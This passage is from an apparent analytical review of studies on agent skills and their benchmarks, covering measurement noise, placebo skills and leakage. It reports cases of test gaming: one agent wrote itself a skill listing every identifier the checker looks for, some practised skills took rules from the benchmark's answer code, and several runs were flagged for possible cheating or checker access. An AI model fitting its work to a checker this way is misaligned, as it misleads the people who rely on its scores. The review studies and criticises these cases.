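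| Model | Curated gain (points) | Runs that loaded a skill | Gain per loaded run (points) | Predicted pass rate, forced loading | Actual pass rate, forced loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.8 | 62.2% | 25.4 | 60.8% | 55.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17.1 | 86.1% | 19.9 | 41.7% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 11.1 | 73.8% | 15.0 | 35.5% | 41.2% |

The predictions are off by 3 to 6 points (too high for Claude and Kimi, too low for Qwen), which is within the noise. This is consistent with the assumption for curated skills, but the test is too weak to confirm it.

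The 18-point figure for public skills is a worse predictor. When Claude rewrote the skills it had found so that they fit each task, it loaded one in 61.1% of runs, up from 16.3%. A gain of 18 points per loaded run would have raised its pass rate to about 47%, but the rate fell slightly, to 37.9%. Rewriting changed the skills, so this isn't a clean test either, but it makes it hard to believe that Claude only needed to load skills more often.

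Comparing runs that loaded a skill with runs that didn't is even worse, because the tasks differ. On a benchmark of office operations, Chalef and colleagues' agents passed 63% to 83% of the runs in which they read the skill written for that task, and 28% to 47% of the runs in which they read only other skills. The software had written skills only from tasks that a stronger model had solved, so the first group contains easier tasks. Chalef and colleagues say the comparison is only descriptive.

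Someone deciding whether to connect an agent to a registry should use the effect of offering skills, because the agent will ignore them in practice as often as it did in the test. The effect of loading them is more relevant to a skill's author, who wants to know whether to improve the instructions or the description.

### How much scores move when nothing changes

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies when it repeats the same tasks. They ran three open-weight models in two harnesses, at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks each word. Each of the 12 combinations ran through the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across combinations. One model, DeepSWE-preview,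 scored from 28.8% to 32.4% in the same harness.

Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, didn't remove the variation. The standard deviation between runs still exceeded 1.5 points in some combinations. Small differences in how servers round numbers and group requests can change a word. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the agent then tried different solutions. Li and colleagues ran all of SkillsBench at temperature zero, so their results contain this noise too.

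If one pass through 500 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and individual runs are equally noisy on SkillsBench, the difference between two arms of 252 runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.0 points, even with the same tasks and no skills in either arm. Claude's 3.0-point registry gain would then be the size of a typical fluctuation between identical experiments. Noise between runs would also be a larger share of the total than in the example above, so extra repeats help more for unpredictable agents than that example suggests.

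*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports Bjarnason and colleagues' calculation that detecting a 2-point improvement on the 500 tasks takes about 9 runs per task, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. For a 3-point gain on 84 tasks, the same formula gives about 24 runs per task in each arm, but Liu and colleagues had only three. Running each task about 24 times per arm would settle whether public skills helped Claude on those 84 tasks. The estimate of 784 tasks is for testing whether they help on other tasks too.

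The noise comes mostly from borderline tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same mid-range model five times on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. A skill is also most likely to change the result on borderline tasks, so chance has the most influence on the tasks that could show a small gain. A single task can account for much of a result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, with one task contributing an advantage of 0.300.

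The computers that run the tests also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allowances of memory and processing power. The pass rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with the benchmark's recommended amounts strictly enforced. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes and other infrastructure failures, which fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. Up to about three times the recommended amounts, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway, and the score didn't change significantly. Beyond that, agents could solve tasks with methods that had previously run out of memory, such as installing large software libraries. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the memory added only 1.5 points.

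Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless the test conditions match. The two arms of a skill experiment normally run under the same resource limits, so much of the noise from those limits should cancel out. It may not if the skill changes what the agent needs. Li and colleagues gave each SkillsBench task between 2 and 10 GB of memory, and a skill that recommends a library needing a lot of memory could fail and look useless under a tight limit but help under a looser one. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

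Timing can also favor one arm. Anthropic's engineers noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, although they haven't measured the effect. Chalef and colleagues ran both arms at the same time because a model's provider can change how it serves the model from one week to the next.

The measured gain also depends on how researchers treat failed runs. In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues counted a timeout as a failure only when they had no completed run to use in its place. Replacing timeouts both with and without skills would hide part of the benefit if skills make an agent faster and so less likely to time out. It would also hide some of the harm if a skill leads the agent into a slow method.

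## Does the gain come from what the skill says, and is that a method or an answer?

Claude Opus 4.6's gain of 15.8 points from curated skills is too large to be noise, but we can't tell from the gain alone what in the skill folders produced it. The extra text may have helped whatever it said, for instance by making the model more careful. The skills may have given the model a method that would also work on other tasks, or something that helps only on this test. Researchers try to distinguish these explanations by giving models irrelevant skills, removing parts of a skill, and comparing the skills with the checkers.

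### Placebo skills

A placebo skill is an irrelevant skill about as long as the real one. If a model does just as well with the placebo, the gain came from the extra text and not from the skill's content.

*SkillCenter* (July 2026), which presents a library of 216,938 skills, reports placebo tests on four models. The main pool was about 2,000 tasks in areas such as SQL, parsing and graph algorithms, each with an exact checker. A model attempted each task with no skill, with three skills found by keyword search in the library, and with three irrelevant skills of matching length. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted the whole pool, and the other models attempted a sample of 503 tasks. Any area in which a model had passed no tasks without skills was left out.

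Two smaller sets covered things the models couldn't know. One had 260 tasks that each depended on an invented rule, such as a made-up checksum, that only an accompanying skill explained. The other had 18 questions about details in real research skills, such as the dose of a reagent or the number of people in a study. For these sets, the team added an arm in which the model received the one skill it needed.

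| Model | Main pool, no skill | Main pool, three retrieved skills | Main pool, three irrelevant skills | Invented rules, right skill | Facts from real skills, right skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 96% | 96% | 98% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 83% | 84% | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 91% | 91% | 100% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 92% | 93% | 99% | 61% |

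On both smaller sets, every model scored 0% in all the other arms.

In the main pool, the retrieved skills did no better than the placebo, a set of irrelevant skills. Haiku passed 77 fewer of its 1,979 tasks with retrieved skills than with none, and 57 fewer with irrelevant ones. The team concludes that the extra text caused these small losses and that the skills' content made no difference. But the models already passed 87% to 96% of these tasks, so even an excellent skill had little room to help. The search also matched only titles and often returned something off-topic. For the 18 factual questions, the library always contained the right skill, but the search returned things like a guide to software monitoring. The main pool therefore shows that badly chosen skills behave like placebos, but it can't show whether well-chosen ones would have done better.

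The jump from 0% on the invented rules shows that a model can read an unfamiliar rule and apply it, although Haiku still failed more than a quarter of the time. The 18 factual questions test even less, because the skill contained each answer. The team calls this result a lower bound on how useful skills can be because its questions were narrow. That seems backwards, since looking up a number is about the easiest thing a skill can help with.

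All of these results come from single answers, with the skill's text pasted into the prompt. The models couldn't use a shell, choose whether to open a skill, or try something and correct it. Agents can do all three, so the results may not apply to them.

Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, also used single answers, but on tasks that left more room for improvement. A Gemini agent wrote one skill for each of four kinds of data work, and nine configurations of older models attempted 56 tasks. The placebo was a guide to setting up office supplies, within 1% of the real skill's length. Models passed 68.3% of tasks with no skill, 67.5% with the real skill and 66.9% with the placebo. The real skill scored 0.6 points higher than the placebo, with an interval from −2.2 to 3.4. Huang didn't test an expert's skill, so we don't know whether a good skill would have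 raised the pass rate on these tasks.

Irrelevant text didn't reliably raise scores in either study, and it sometimes lowered them a little. Neither study tested agents, but the results make it unlikely that extra text alone explains a gain of 16.6 points in SkillsBench.

### Placebos for agents

Agent studies with a placebo arm are hard to find. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the longer context could explain part of their gain, and leave length-matched controls to future work. Dong and colleagues plan three skill arms, none of which is a placebo.

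An agent also needs a different placebo than a model that answers once does. It sees only a skill's header at first and would usually not open an irrelevant skill, so adding one would mostly test the effect of 100 extra tokens. A better design would give the agent the same instruction to load a skill in both arms, with the placebo in one and the curated skill in the other, so that the arms differ only in what the agent reads.

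*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) separates the effect of a skill's content from the agent's ability to select it. It measures each skill's gain alone and then among plausible alternatives, and calls the second gain minus the first the routing premium. If a skill adds 12 points alone and 5 among alternatives, the premium is −7 and the skill's author should probably improve its description. The paper also treats a premium near zero as a warning, although that would normally mean the agent lost nothing by having to choose.

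Some SkillsBench runs accidentally contained something close to a placebo. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, audited the benchmark's source code and public run records. The benchmark's maintainers had extracted the opening prompts of 190 OpenHands runs, 184 with curated skills and six without. In 155 of the 184, the prompt listed 48 skills built into the harness, followed by the one to seven skills for the task. Four of the six no-skill prompts listed the same 48.

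In those four runs, the "no skills" condition still included 48 skills that nobody had chosen for the task. If this was common, the presence of skill headers alone can't explain much of the gain in OpenHands, because both arms had many of them. The long list may also be one reason skills helped less in OpenHands than in the developers' own harnesses.

### Removing parts of a skill

A skill can contain steps, worked examples, reference notes and scripts. Li and colleagues downloaded 767,430 public skills and found that 59.9% consisted only of a SKILL.md file.

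Huang kept the core procedure in the model-written skills and deleted the worked examples, the reference notes or both. The complete skills, the three reduced versions and the condition with no skill all scored between 67.3% and 68.5%. Compared with having no skill, having the procedure and examples changed 20 combinations of task and model from fail to pass and 19 from pass to fail. Since the complete skills didn't help, the deletions can't show which part of a useful skill matters.

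*SKILL.nb* (2026) turns some steps of a web agent's skill into code and keeps written instructions as a fallback for when the code doesn't work. On 258 hard tasks, the full system succeeded 38.4% of the time (interval 32.6% to 44.4%), more often than any version with a part removed, including the one without the fallback. Without the code, the agent also used more tokens per success and relied more on the fallback. The paper treats the comparison as a diagnostic because it comes from a single pass through the tasks.

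*LH-Bench* (2026) removed an expert's entire written workflow for turning Figma designs into code but left the agents' tools in place. Judges scored the results from 1 to 5. The workflow raised the average score by 0.87 in Codex, 0.15 in Claude Code and 0.05 in Gemini CLI. Codex improved most at checking its own build (1.00 to 2.67), because without the workflow it hardly ever previewed and revised its work. Only two of the seven runs without the workflow produced something that could go online. Seven pairs of runs are too few to rank the harnesses, but this one step, previewing and revising, plausibly accounts for much of the gain in Codex.

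*SkillAlchemy* (2026) removed four stages, one at a time, from the process that writes a skill. GPT-5.5 in Codex then used the resulting skills on SkillsBench tasks from three domains, and each removal lowered the score by 5.0 to 15.7 points. Removing the stage that organises findings from source material into a fixed structure lowered the score most in Software Engineering and Natural Science. This shows that a skill's content affects the score, but not which parts of a finished skill the agent uses.

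The form of a skill may matter as well as the information in it. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues turned the same records of earlier runs into either a cleaned-up log or a SKILL.md. Skills beat logs by 6.06 points on average. With records of five successful runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex passed 75.5% of attempts with the skill, 44.5% with the log and 59.4% with neither. The researchers think the logs distracted the agent with dead ends and irrelevant detail.

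They also compared transcripts and labelled what the skills had done for the agent. In 65.7% of the skill cases the label was "procedural anchoring", meaning that the skill kept the agent to a reliable sequence of setup, tool use and checks. The skill supplied a missing fact in only 4.5%. This is the opposite of SkillCenter's account, in which a skill helps only when it contains something the model doesn't know. Both could be right, since SkillCenter's team built its tasks around missing facts, and agents doing ordinary work more often fail by straying from a sound procedure. However, the setup describes collecting runs for each selected task and testing on "the same target tasks", so some skills may have come from attempts at the task they were tested on. An agent with such a skill would be repeating steps that had already worked on that task.

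### How many skills, and how long?

Li and colleagues grouped the SkillsBench tasks by the number of skills attached to each, and separately by the total length of each task's SKILL.md files.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | No skills | With skills | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 23 | 32.2% | 50.2% | 18.0 |
| Two or three skills | 43 | 34.4% | 53.4% | 19.0 |
| Four or more skills | 21 | 34.8% | 44.9% | 10.1 |
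| Shortest quarter | 22 | 37.6% | 56.6% | 19.0 |
| Second quarter | 22 | 19.8% | 41.2% | 21.5 |
| Longer than the median, except the longest 5% | 38 | 39.3% | 53.8% | 14.5 |
| Longest 5% | 5 | 39.3% | 40.0% | 0.7 |

They call these "design ablations" and conclude that compact skills work better than exhaustive ones. But they didn't remove or shorten any skills, and each row covers different tasks. A task with five skills is probably a larger job than a task with one, and it might have gained just as little with only its best two skills.

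The numbers are also uncertain. If the gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.30, as assumed earlier, the difference between 19.0 and 10.1 points has a standard error of about 8 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The 0.7 comes from only five tasks. Some of the extra skills also weren't real skills. Zhang and Long found that four tasks include a folder named after a job title, such as "senior-data-engineer", and that two of these folders contain placeholder code.

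The conclusion is still plausible, because a long skill uses up context and can include more advice that doesn't apply. Testing it properly would mean removing some of the skills from tasks that have four or more, then rerunning those tasks.

### From a general method to the answer

A skill's content can count as help or cheating, depending on how specific it is. The PDF form example from the first section shows the range of specificity.

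| Content | What a PDF skill might contain | Where it would help |
|---|---|---|
| General method | List the form's fields before filling them in, and read them back afterwards | Almost any form |
| Field convention | Tax forms of this kind round amounts down to whole dollars | Other forms of that kind |
| Task detail | On this form, the box for "married" is called cb_17 | Only this form |
| Answer | Tick cb_17 and enter 41,250 in box 9 | Only this applicant |

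The last two rows describe leakage. A gain from leakage is real, but it shows only that the agent can copy or follow a hint. SkillCenter's 18 questions belong in the bottom row, and its invented rules belong somewhere in the middle.

Li and colleagues use several checks to keep the bottom rows out. One of four automated checks uses an agent built on Claude Code to look for leakage. It rejects a skill that contains the task's filenames, paths, constants or expected outputs, the exact commands that solve the task, or references to its tests. A maintainer then judges whether the skill would be useful for similar tasks outside the benchmark. The rules also require contributors to write skills independently of the benchmark. However, *SkillsBench Review* found that the task's author had committed every skill file it examined. That is hard to reconcile with the rule, although a contributor could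 have committed a skill that already existed.

*SkillRevise* (2026), a method for improving model-written skills from records of earlier attempts, draws the line between method and answer separately for each benchmark. On SkillsBench, a revised skill can tell the agent how to find or check a value but can't contain the value. On SWE-Skills-Bench, a recipe for patching a particular repository counts as leakage. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, a skill can explain how to keep track of objects but can't give their locations in a particular room. The paper's manual audit found no direct answers in the final skills. The paper acknowledges that the audit can't prove every draft was free of answers, and that feedback from a checker can still push a skill towards what that checker tests.

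That last problem is hard to catch with any of these rules. Even without constants or filenames, a skill can reveal which of several reasonable choices the checker will accept.

### What the largest gains contain

Liu and colleagues object that SkillsBench's skills are tailored too closely to their tasks, as with the three skills that nearly spell out how to count flood days at river stations.

Li and colleagues' own audit partly supports the objection. They compared transcripts from the ten most improved tasks to see what the skills had contributed. Two skills came with a script whose defaults were already calibrated, and two named the right data source and explained a quirk in reading it. One specified the exact file format that the checker inspects, and three described a property of the solution that the checker tests for. Li and colleagues advise skill authors to concentrate on "verifier-facing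 detail an agent cannot infer". This is good advice for raising a benchmark score, but some of that detail may be useful only to someone whose work goes through the same checker.

Zhang and Long looked for cases in which the checker demands something that the skill mentions and the task prompt doesn't. They found three, all among the ten most improved tasks:

- *Earthquake distance.* The agent must calculate how far an earthquake was from the edge of a tectonic plate, to within 0.01 km. The skill names the map projection that produced the reference answer, and the prompt doesn't mention projections. Zhang and Long calculated the distance in three standard ways and got 3,553 km, 3,878 km and 4,153 km. Only 3,878 km passes.
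- *Protein spreadsheet.* The prompt asks for Excel formulas, but the checker reads only the results stored in the file, which some Python libraries don't calculate. The skill tells the agent to recalculate before saving. Two workbooks with identical formulas passed three and six of the six tests, depending on whether the results were stored.
- *Flood days.* The prompt doesn't define a flood. The skills specify the US National Weather Service's "minor flood stage" and count a day if its highest water level reaches that threshold.

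The earthquake task is the most troubling because it marks the great-circle distance, the shortest distance over the Earth's surface, as wrong. That distance is 3,553 km, and in the failed run that Li and colleagues describe, the agent answered 3,562 km. They blame a wrong coordinate on the plate boundary, but the answer is close to the great-circle distance and may have been reasonable. A skill that raises the score on this task mostly shows the agent which method the task's author used.

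The spreadsheet advice is more useful, because a person who opens a file with no stored results may see blank cells. The flood definition is a real convention that a hydrologist might well choose, but a careful agent could choose another.

Accounts of the flood task disagree about what its skill teaches. In their case study, Li and colleagues say it teaches the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, which estimates how often floods of a given size occur. Liu and colleagues describe a skill for counting days above a threshold, as do Zhang and Long. Li and colleagues' own audit mentions a data source but no statistical method. The case study is probably out of date or mistaken. If so, agents without the skill may have failed because they had to guess what counted as a flood, rather than because they chose the wrong distribution.

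In Zhang and Long's data, the three tasks gained 74.6 points on average, and removing them lowers the average gain from 18.7 to 16.1 points. Their data come from earlier exports of the runs, so the figures differ from the published ones. Removing the same tasks from Li and colleagues' published results lowers the gain from 16.6 points to about 14.8. These drops overstate the effect of the hidden requirements, because the skills also contain ordinary guidance. Zhang and Long have written new prompts that state each requirement openly, but haven't yet run agents with them. Any gain that remained on these tasks with the new prompts would have to come from the rest of the skill.

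No one seems to have done a similar check on the largest gain, from 1.9% to 94.4% on the task about replaying a language model's cache. Zhang and Long name it as an obvious next case. The skill for this task is one of the two with a ready-made script and calibrated defaults. The skill is a good reusable tool if those defaults are what any engineer would use, but if they're the settings that the checker expects, the agent only has to run the script to get the answer. The published descriptions don't show which is true.

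Even if all ten of the largest gains came from leakage, the other 77 tasks would still have gained about 10 points on average. Some of their skills may leak too, but not all of them could be answer keys. Zhang and Long found three tasks where the skill recommends a different method from the benchmark's own solution. In an exam-scheduling task, the skill's formulation needs about 245,000 yes-or-no variables, whereas the benchmark's solution uses a much lighter randomised search. In a task about grouping clouds on Mars, calculating distances the skill's way would take about 24 minutes, compared with 23 seconds in the benchmark's solution. All three tasks are among the 13 on which agents did slightly worse with skills, but the losses are small enough to be chance, and Zhang and Long didn't check whether the agents followed the skills' methods.

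The clearest case in SkillsBench of a skill that gives the answer instead of a method was written by an agent. In a side experiment, agents wrote skills for themselves inside the test environment. For a task to fix a web page whose layout jumps around as it loads, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a skill that named the faulty components, listed every identifier the checker looks for, and gave the order of the repairs. Runs with this skill always passed, while runs with the curated skill, which gives general guidance and a measuring tool, always failed. The automated leakage check covers skills that contributors submit, so it would not have stopped this.

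### Skills and answers that are already public

SkillsBench's tasks and skills are on GitHub, so an agent that searches a registry may find the skill written for the task it is being tested on. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K2.5 gained 11.7 points when the collection included those skills and lost 2.0 when it did not.

Removing a test's skills from a registry is hard because the registry may also hold copies and near-copies of them. In SkillCenter's library, the same skill for editing PowerPoint files appears word for word in 41 repositories. About 27% of the skills collected from GitHub are near-duplicates of others, often with only a version number or a few lines changed. Deleting exact copies would leave these near-duplicates, and SkillCenter's method for finding them can't detect a paraphrase. A researcher who wants a registry arm without the test's skills would have to search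 for each curated skill by its content and read the closest matches.

Not every match is leakage, however. Li and colleagues say that some contributors took their skills from public repositories. If a skill was public before anyone wrote the task, the agent does what it would do in real use when it finds the skill. The registry gain is misleading only if someone wrote the skill because of the test.

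The open web can also expose answers. SkillsBench's repository contains the reference solutions and the checkers, so an agent with full internet access could find the solution to its own task. Each task declares whether the agent has no network access, access to listed addresses, or access to the whole internet. If agents in both arms found the solution, both pass rates would be too high and the gain would shrink. In an internal audit of 2,333 runs, the benchmark's maintainers flagged 58 for unusual skill loading or for skills leaking into the no-skill arm, and another 7 for possible cheating or access to the checker. Not all of these cases were confirmed.

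Blocking the network doesn't help if a model saw the material during training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, and it becomes more likely with each new generation of models. A model that has memorised a curated skill would pass more tasks without it, so the skill would appear to add less.

Dong and colleagues avoid some of this by publishing each skill's purpose but not its text. This makes the skills less likely to appear in a registry or in training data, but outsiders can't check them for leakage. One compromise would be to show the text to independent auditors, or to publish it after a fixed period and replace the tasks.

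### Trying a skill on sibling tasks

The most direct way to tell a method from an answer is to test the skill on *sibling tasks*, tasks of the same kind that its author never saw. Suppose the flood skills raise the pass rate by 67 points on the benchmark's own task. Somebody who hasn't read the skills then writes more tasks, some about floods at other stations and in other years, and others about droughts at the same stations. If the gain is 60 points on the other floods and 5 on the droughts, the skills contain a reusable method for counting flood days but not for analysing river data in general. If the gain on the other floods is close to zero, the original 67 points came from details specific to the benchmark's task.

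The sibling tasks also need their own checkers, or prompts that state every requirement. Otherwise a hidden convention would carry over to them. For example, an agent with the earthquake skill would probably score well on a hundred other earthquakes if all the reference answers used the same unstated map projection.

Li and colleagues ask reviewers to judge whether a skill would help with similar tasks, but they don't report testing whether it does. The nearest evidence comes from the two studies, by Han and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which the skill's author had never seen the task. Both found smaller gains than SkillsBench did, but the tasks and scoring differ too much for the gap to measure leakage.

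Cheng and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because it uses the same tasks and harnesses for both kinds of skill. When a marketplace skill replaced the curated one, GPT-5.5 kept about 45% of its gain and DeepSeek V4 Flash about 73%. The lost gain reflects both leakage and legitimate differences, since a marketplace skill can be less relevant or worse.

When software writes skills from records of earlier work, researchers can automate the check with cross-validation. They split the tasks into groups called folds, have the software write skills from all the folds except one, test the skills on that one, and repeat for each fold. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) uses this type of design. Each test run has access only to the skills for its own fold, and each task runs five times per arm. Software can start over for each fold with no memory of earlier tasks, but a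 human expert can't, so testing an expert's skill requires a second person to write new tasks.

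## Whose know-how is in a skill that a model wrote?

A person or a model can write a skill, and researchers sometimes test a model with a skill it wrote itself. Suppose an agent fills in the PDF form using a folder that the same model wrote earlier. The curated gain normally measures what the folder adds to the model, but here everything in the folder came from the model or from whatever it looked at while writing. The experiments include four kinds of author.

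| Author | What the author works from | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|
| A human expert | Knowledge of the field, and sometimes of the test | What somebody else's know-how adds |
| The tested model, before the task | Its training and the task's files | Whether writing a method down first helps a model that already had it |
| The tested model, after practice | Its own attempts, plus whatever shows it which ones succeeded | What the model can learn from attempts and feedback |
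| A stronger model | Its own successful attempts | How much of one model's ability another can take over by reading |

Some "human" skills in the first row may be partly a model's work. In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues require people to write the task instructions, and they screen those instructions with an AI detector. Under their published rules, skills should be accurate and reusable, but the rules don't mention screening skills with a detector.

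### Skills written before the task

For the later edition of SkillsBench, Li and colleagues split the arm in which the model writes its own skills into two sessions. The first agent received the task and Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill about writing skills, but not the task's curated skills. Its instructions were to write skills for this type of task and not to solve the task. A second agent with the same model and harness then attempted the task with the new skills installed, but without the first agent's reasoning.

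| Configuration | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points. Claude's pass rate fell even though these runs used a higher reasoning setting than its baseline runs. Of 261 runs per model, 3 are missing for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.5 and 8 for Gemini. If the missing runs counted as failures, which the paper's fixed denominator suggests, they explain at most 1.1 points of each of the first two drops and 3.1 points of Gemini's.

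Li and colleagues then read a small set of transcripts, which they chose because the arms differed sharply on those tasks, and found four things going on:

- *The agent ignored the skills.* In 10 of the 12 transcripts they audited from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, opened or mentioned them.
- *Writing used up the run.* In Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial. On a task about exporting a 3D scene, the first agent had already produced a correct export in a temporary folder, but the log ends while it is still writing SKILL.md. Claude passes this task both with curated skills and with none.
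- *The skill contained a confident mistake.* On a task about the mass of a scanned object, the skill stated that the coordinates were in millimetres and built the conversion into a script. Both agents that used the script were out by a factor of a thousand.
- *The skill contained the answer.* This happened on the web-page task described in the previous section.

The millimetre mistake is less serious than it sounds, because ten days after these runs the maintainers changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well. The curated skill had warned against that reading, so on this task it mainly told the agent which of two conventions the checker accepted at the time.

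The first cause can't explain the drops either. A skill that the agent never opens adds only a line or two to the context, which seems unlikely to lower the scores of GPT-5.5 and Gemini by 11 points each. The audited runs may not be typical, since Li and colleagues picked extreme cases. Or the runs with self-written skills may have differed from the baseline runs in some other way, such as how timeouts were treated, since they came from a separate campaign. Either way, the 11-point drops are weak evidence of how much the models know.

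### Why the first edition found a smaller drop

The February edition of SkillsBench reported that self-written skills lowered scores by an average of only 1.3 points across the five configurations tested with them. GPT-5.2 in Codex lost 5.6 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.4, and the other three Claude models lost between 0 and 2.1. The averages in the same results table, 24.3% without skills and 21.0% with self-written ones, can't be subtracted to find the drop because the first covers seven configurations.

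The two editions tested different things under the same name. In the February edition, a single agent wrote down the relevant procedures and then solved the task with everything it had worked out still in its context. In the later edition, the know-how had to be captured in a folder, and a fresh agent had to notice the folder and trust it. The February version is closer to asking a model to plan before it acts, and a plan unsurprisingly makes little difference to a model that can plan anyway.

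The models also changed completely between the editions, so we can't tell from the papers how much of the difference comes from the design. A later result suggests that the design matters, though. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna write its own skills and then use them on 83 SkillsBench tasks. It scored 42.9%, against 45.5% with no skills. Although the model was newer, that 2.6-point drop is much closer to February's result than to the later edition's.

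The evidence supports the claim that a model gets no benefit from a skill it wrote without trying the task. Li and colleagues drew a broader conclusion in February, that effective skills need human expertise that models can't reliably write down for themselves.

### Skills written after practice

Practice changes the result a good deal. Tao and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna, running in Codex, improve a skill by trial and error. The same model did the tasks and wrote the skill, so nothing came from a stronger one. For each task the procedure was roughly this:

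1. Start with a nearly empty skill, which identifies the task but gives only generic advice.
2. Attempt a training version of the task with the current skill.
3. Read the record of the attempt, along with the training task's checker and reference solution, and work out what went wrong.
4. Write one or two revised skills, score them on a validation set, and have a reviewer with a fresh context accept or reject each.
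5. Keep the version that looks best and repeat, up to a total of four revisions.

The instructions for this procedure are themselves a skill, and the agent had earlier used the procedure to improve them. This is the "recursive self-improvement" in the paper's subtitle. The model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training, never change.

| Skill | Pass rate on 83 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
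| Self-written before the task | 42.9% |
| Written with Anthropic's skill-creator, automated | 48.0% |
| Improved by practice with SkillEvolver, an earlier method | 54.5% |
| Improved by practice, with the original instructions | 55.9% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Improved by practice, with the improved instructions | 60.7% |

With the standard deviation of 0.30 assumed earlier, the interval on 83 tasks is about ±6.5 points, so the gain of 15.2 points over no skills is large enough to be real, but the lead of 4.3 points over human skills is less certain. Five mathematics tasks, on which the practised skills scored 92% and the human ones 40%, account for about 3 of the 4.3 points. On the other 78 tasks, the lead is little more than a point. The practised skills also led with another model (66.5% against 61.2%) and in another harness (56.9% against 53.3%), but those tests used the same tasks.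 Practice seems to have produced skills about as good as the human ones.

The human and practised skills helped with different things, however. The human skills did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. On the tasks that Luna never passed alone but passed at least 40% of the time with human skills, its pass rate with the practised skills was only 29.2%. On 19 other tasks, Luna never succeeded either alone or with human skills, but its pass rate with the practised skills was 30.5%. Some of that 30.5% is luck, because tasks picked for scoring zero can only score the same or higher the next time. Still, the two sets of skills evidently contain different know-how.

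### What the practising model was allowed to see

Tao and colleagues had the model practise on a training version of each task and scored it on a held-out version. Both versions came from a dataset in *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Zhang, Zhu and colleagues deleted the curated skills from the training material, restricted which files the practising agent could open, and had a separate agent check each new skill for details copied from the training version. They argue that reading the training version's tests and solutions is legitimate, as in any supervised learning, so long as nothing leaks from the held-out version.

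The two versions of a task probably share a structure and differ in their data, since SkillEvolver's procedure marks every constant in the training version as either fixed or liable to change. A skill learned on one version is therefore tested on the easiest kind of sibling task.

One skill that Tao and colleagues print in full shows what the model took from this material. The task is to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. With the starting skill, Luna failed all its test runs. During practice, its individual parts passed but the combined files didn't. In its notes, the model attributed this to the code that generates the expected answer, which assigns each part to its nearest named group and converts it to the scene's overall coordinates. The revised skill includes both rules and a script that applies them. With it, Luna passed all five test runs.

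So the decisive rule came from the benchmark's own answer code. The skill also includes an example command with specific file paths, which Li and colleagues' leakage rules would probably not allow in a human-written skill. Its description, which the model could tune, tells the agent to load the skill before opening any files. Human-written skills rely on the agent noticing them, so part of the practised skills' advantage may come from better descriptions.

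The procedure needs training tasks, validation tasks for choosing between revisions, and test tasks. SkillEvolver describes only two versions of each task, and Tao and colleagues don't explain where the third set comes from. If the validation tasks overlapped with the test tasks, picking the best of up to five versions of a skill would by itself raise the score. The 3D-scene task also seems to have been among the tasks the agent used to improve its own instructions.

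Another reason for caution is that a method for writing skills can look much better in its inventors' experiments than in a competitor's. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, the earlier method, SkillEvolver, raised Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code from 29.9% to 56.8%, compared with 43.6% for human skills. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, which used a different model and harness, the same method finished 1.9 points behind the human skills.

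### Skills from a stronger model

Chalef and colleagues' company, Zep AI, sells software that writes skills from records of agents' work. For *Learning by Doing*, they had a strong model attempt every task in a benchmark, and the software wrote skills from the attempts that an independent check confirmed as successful. Weaker models then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills.

The skills raised the pass rate of all three weaker models at every reasoning setting, by 4.5 to 18.8 points. In one comparison, skills from Claude Opus 5.5's successes raised GPT-6 Luna's pass rate at its low reasoning setting from 13.1% to 21.6%. Opus 5.5's own pass rate was 57.2%, so the skills closed about a fifth of the gap between the two models.

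The researchers tested these skills on the same tasks the skills came from. Most of the gain was on tasks that the teacher had solved, and Chalef and colleagues state that their main benchmarks don't test transfer to new tasks. The software is meant to keep the details of any one case out of a skill. For example, a skill it wrote for ALFWorld, the simulated household, tells the agent to go to wherever the item is, cool it in the cooling appliance and take it to the requested place, without naming a particular room or object. But even a skill with no names or numbers gives the weaker model a method that works on that particular task.

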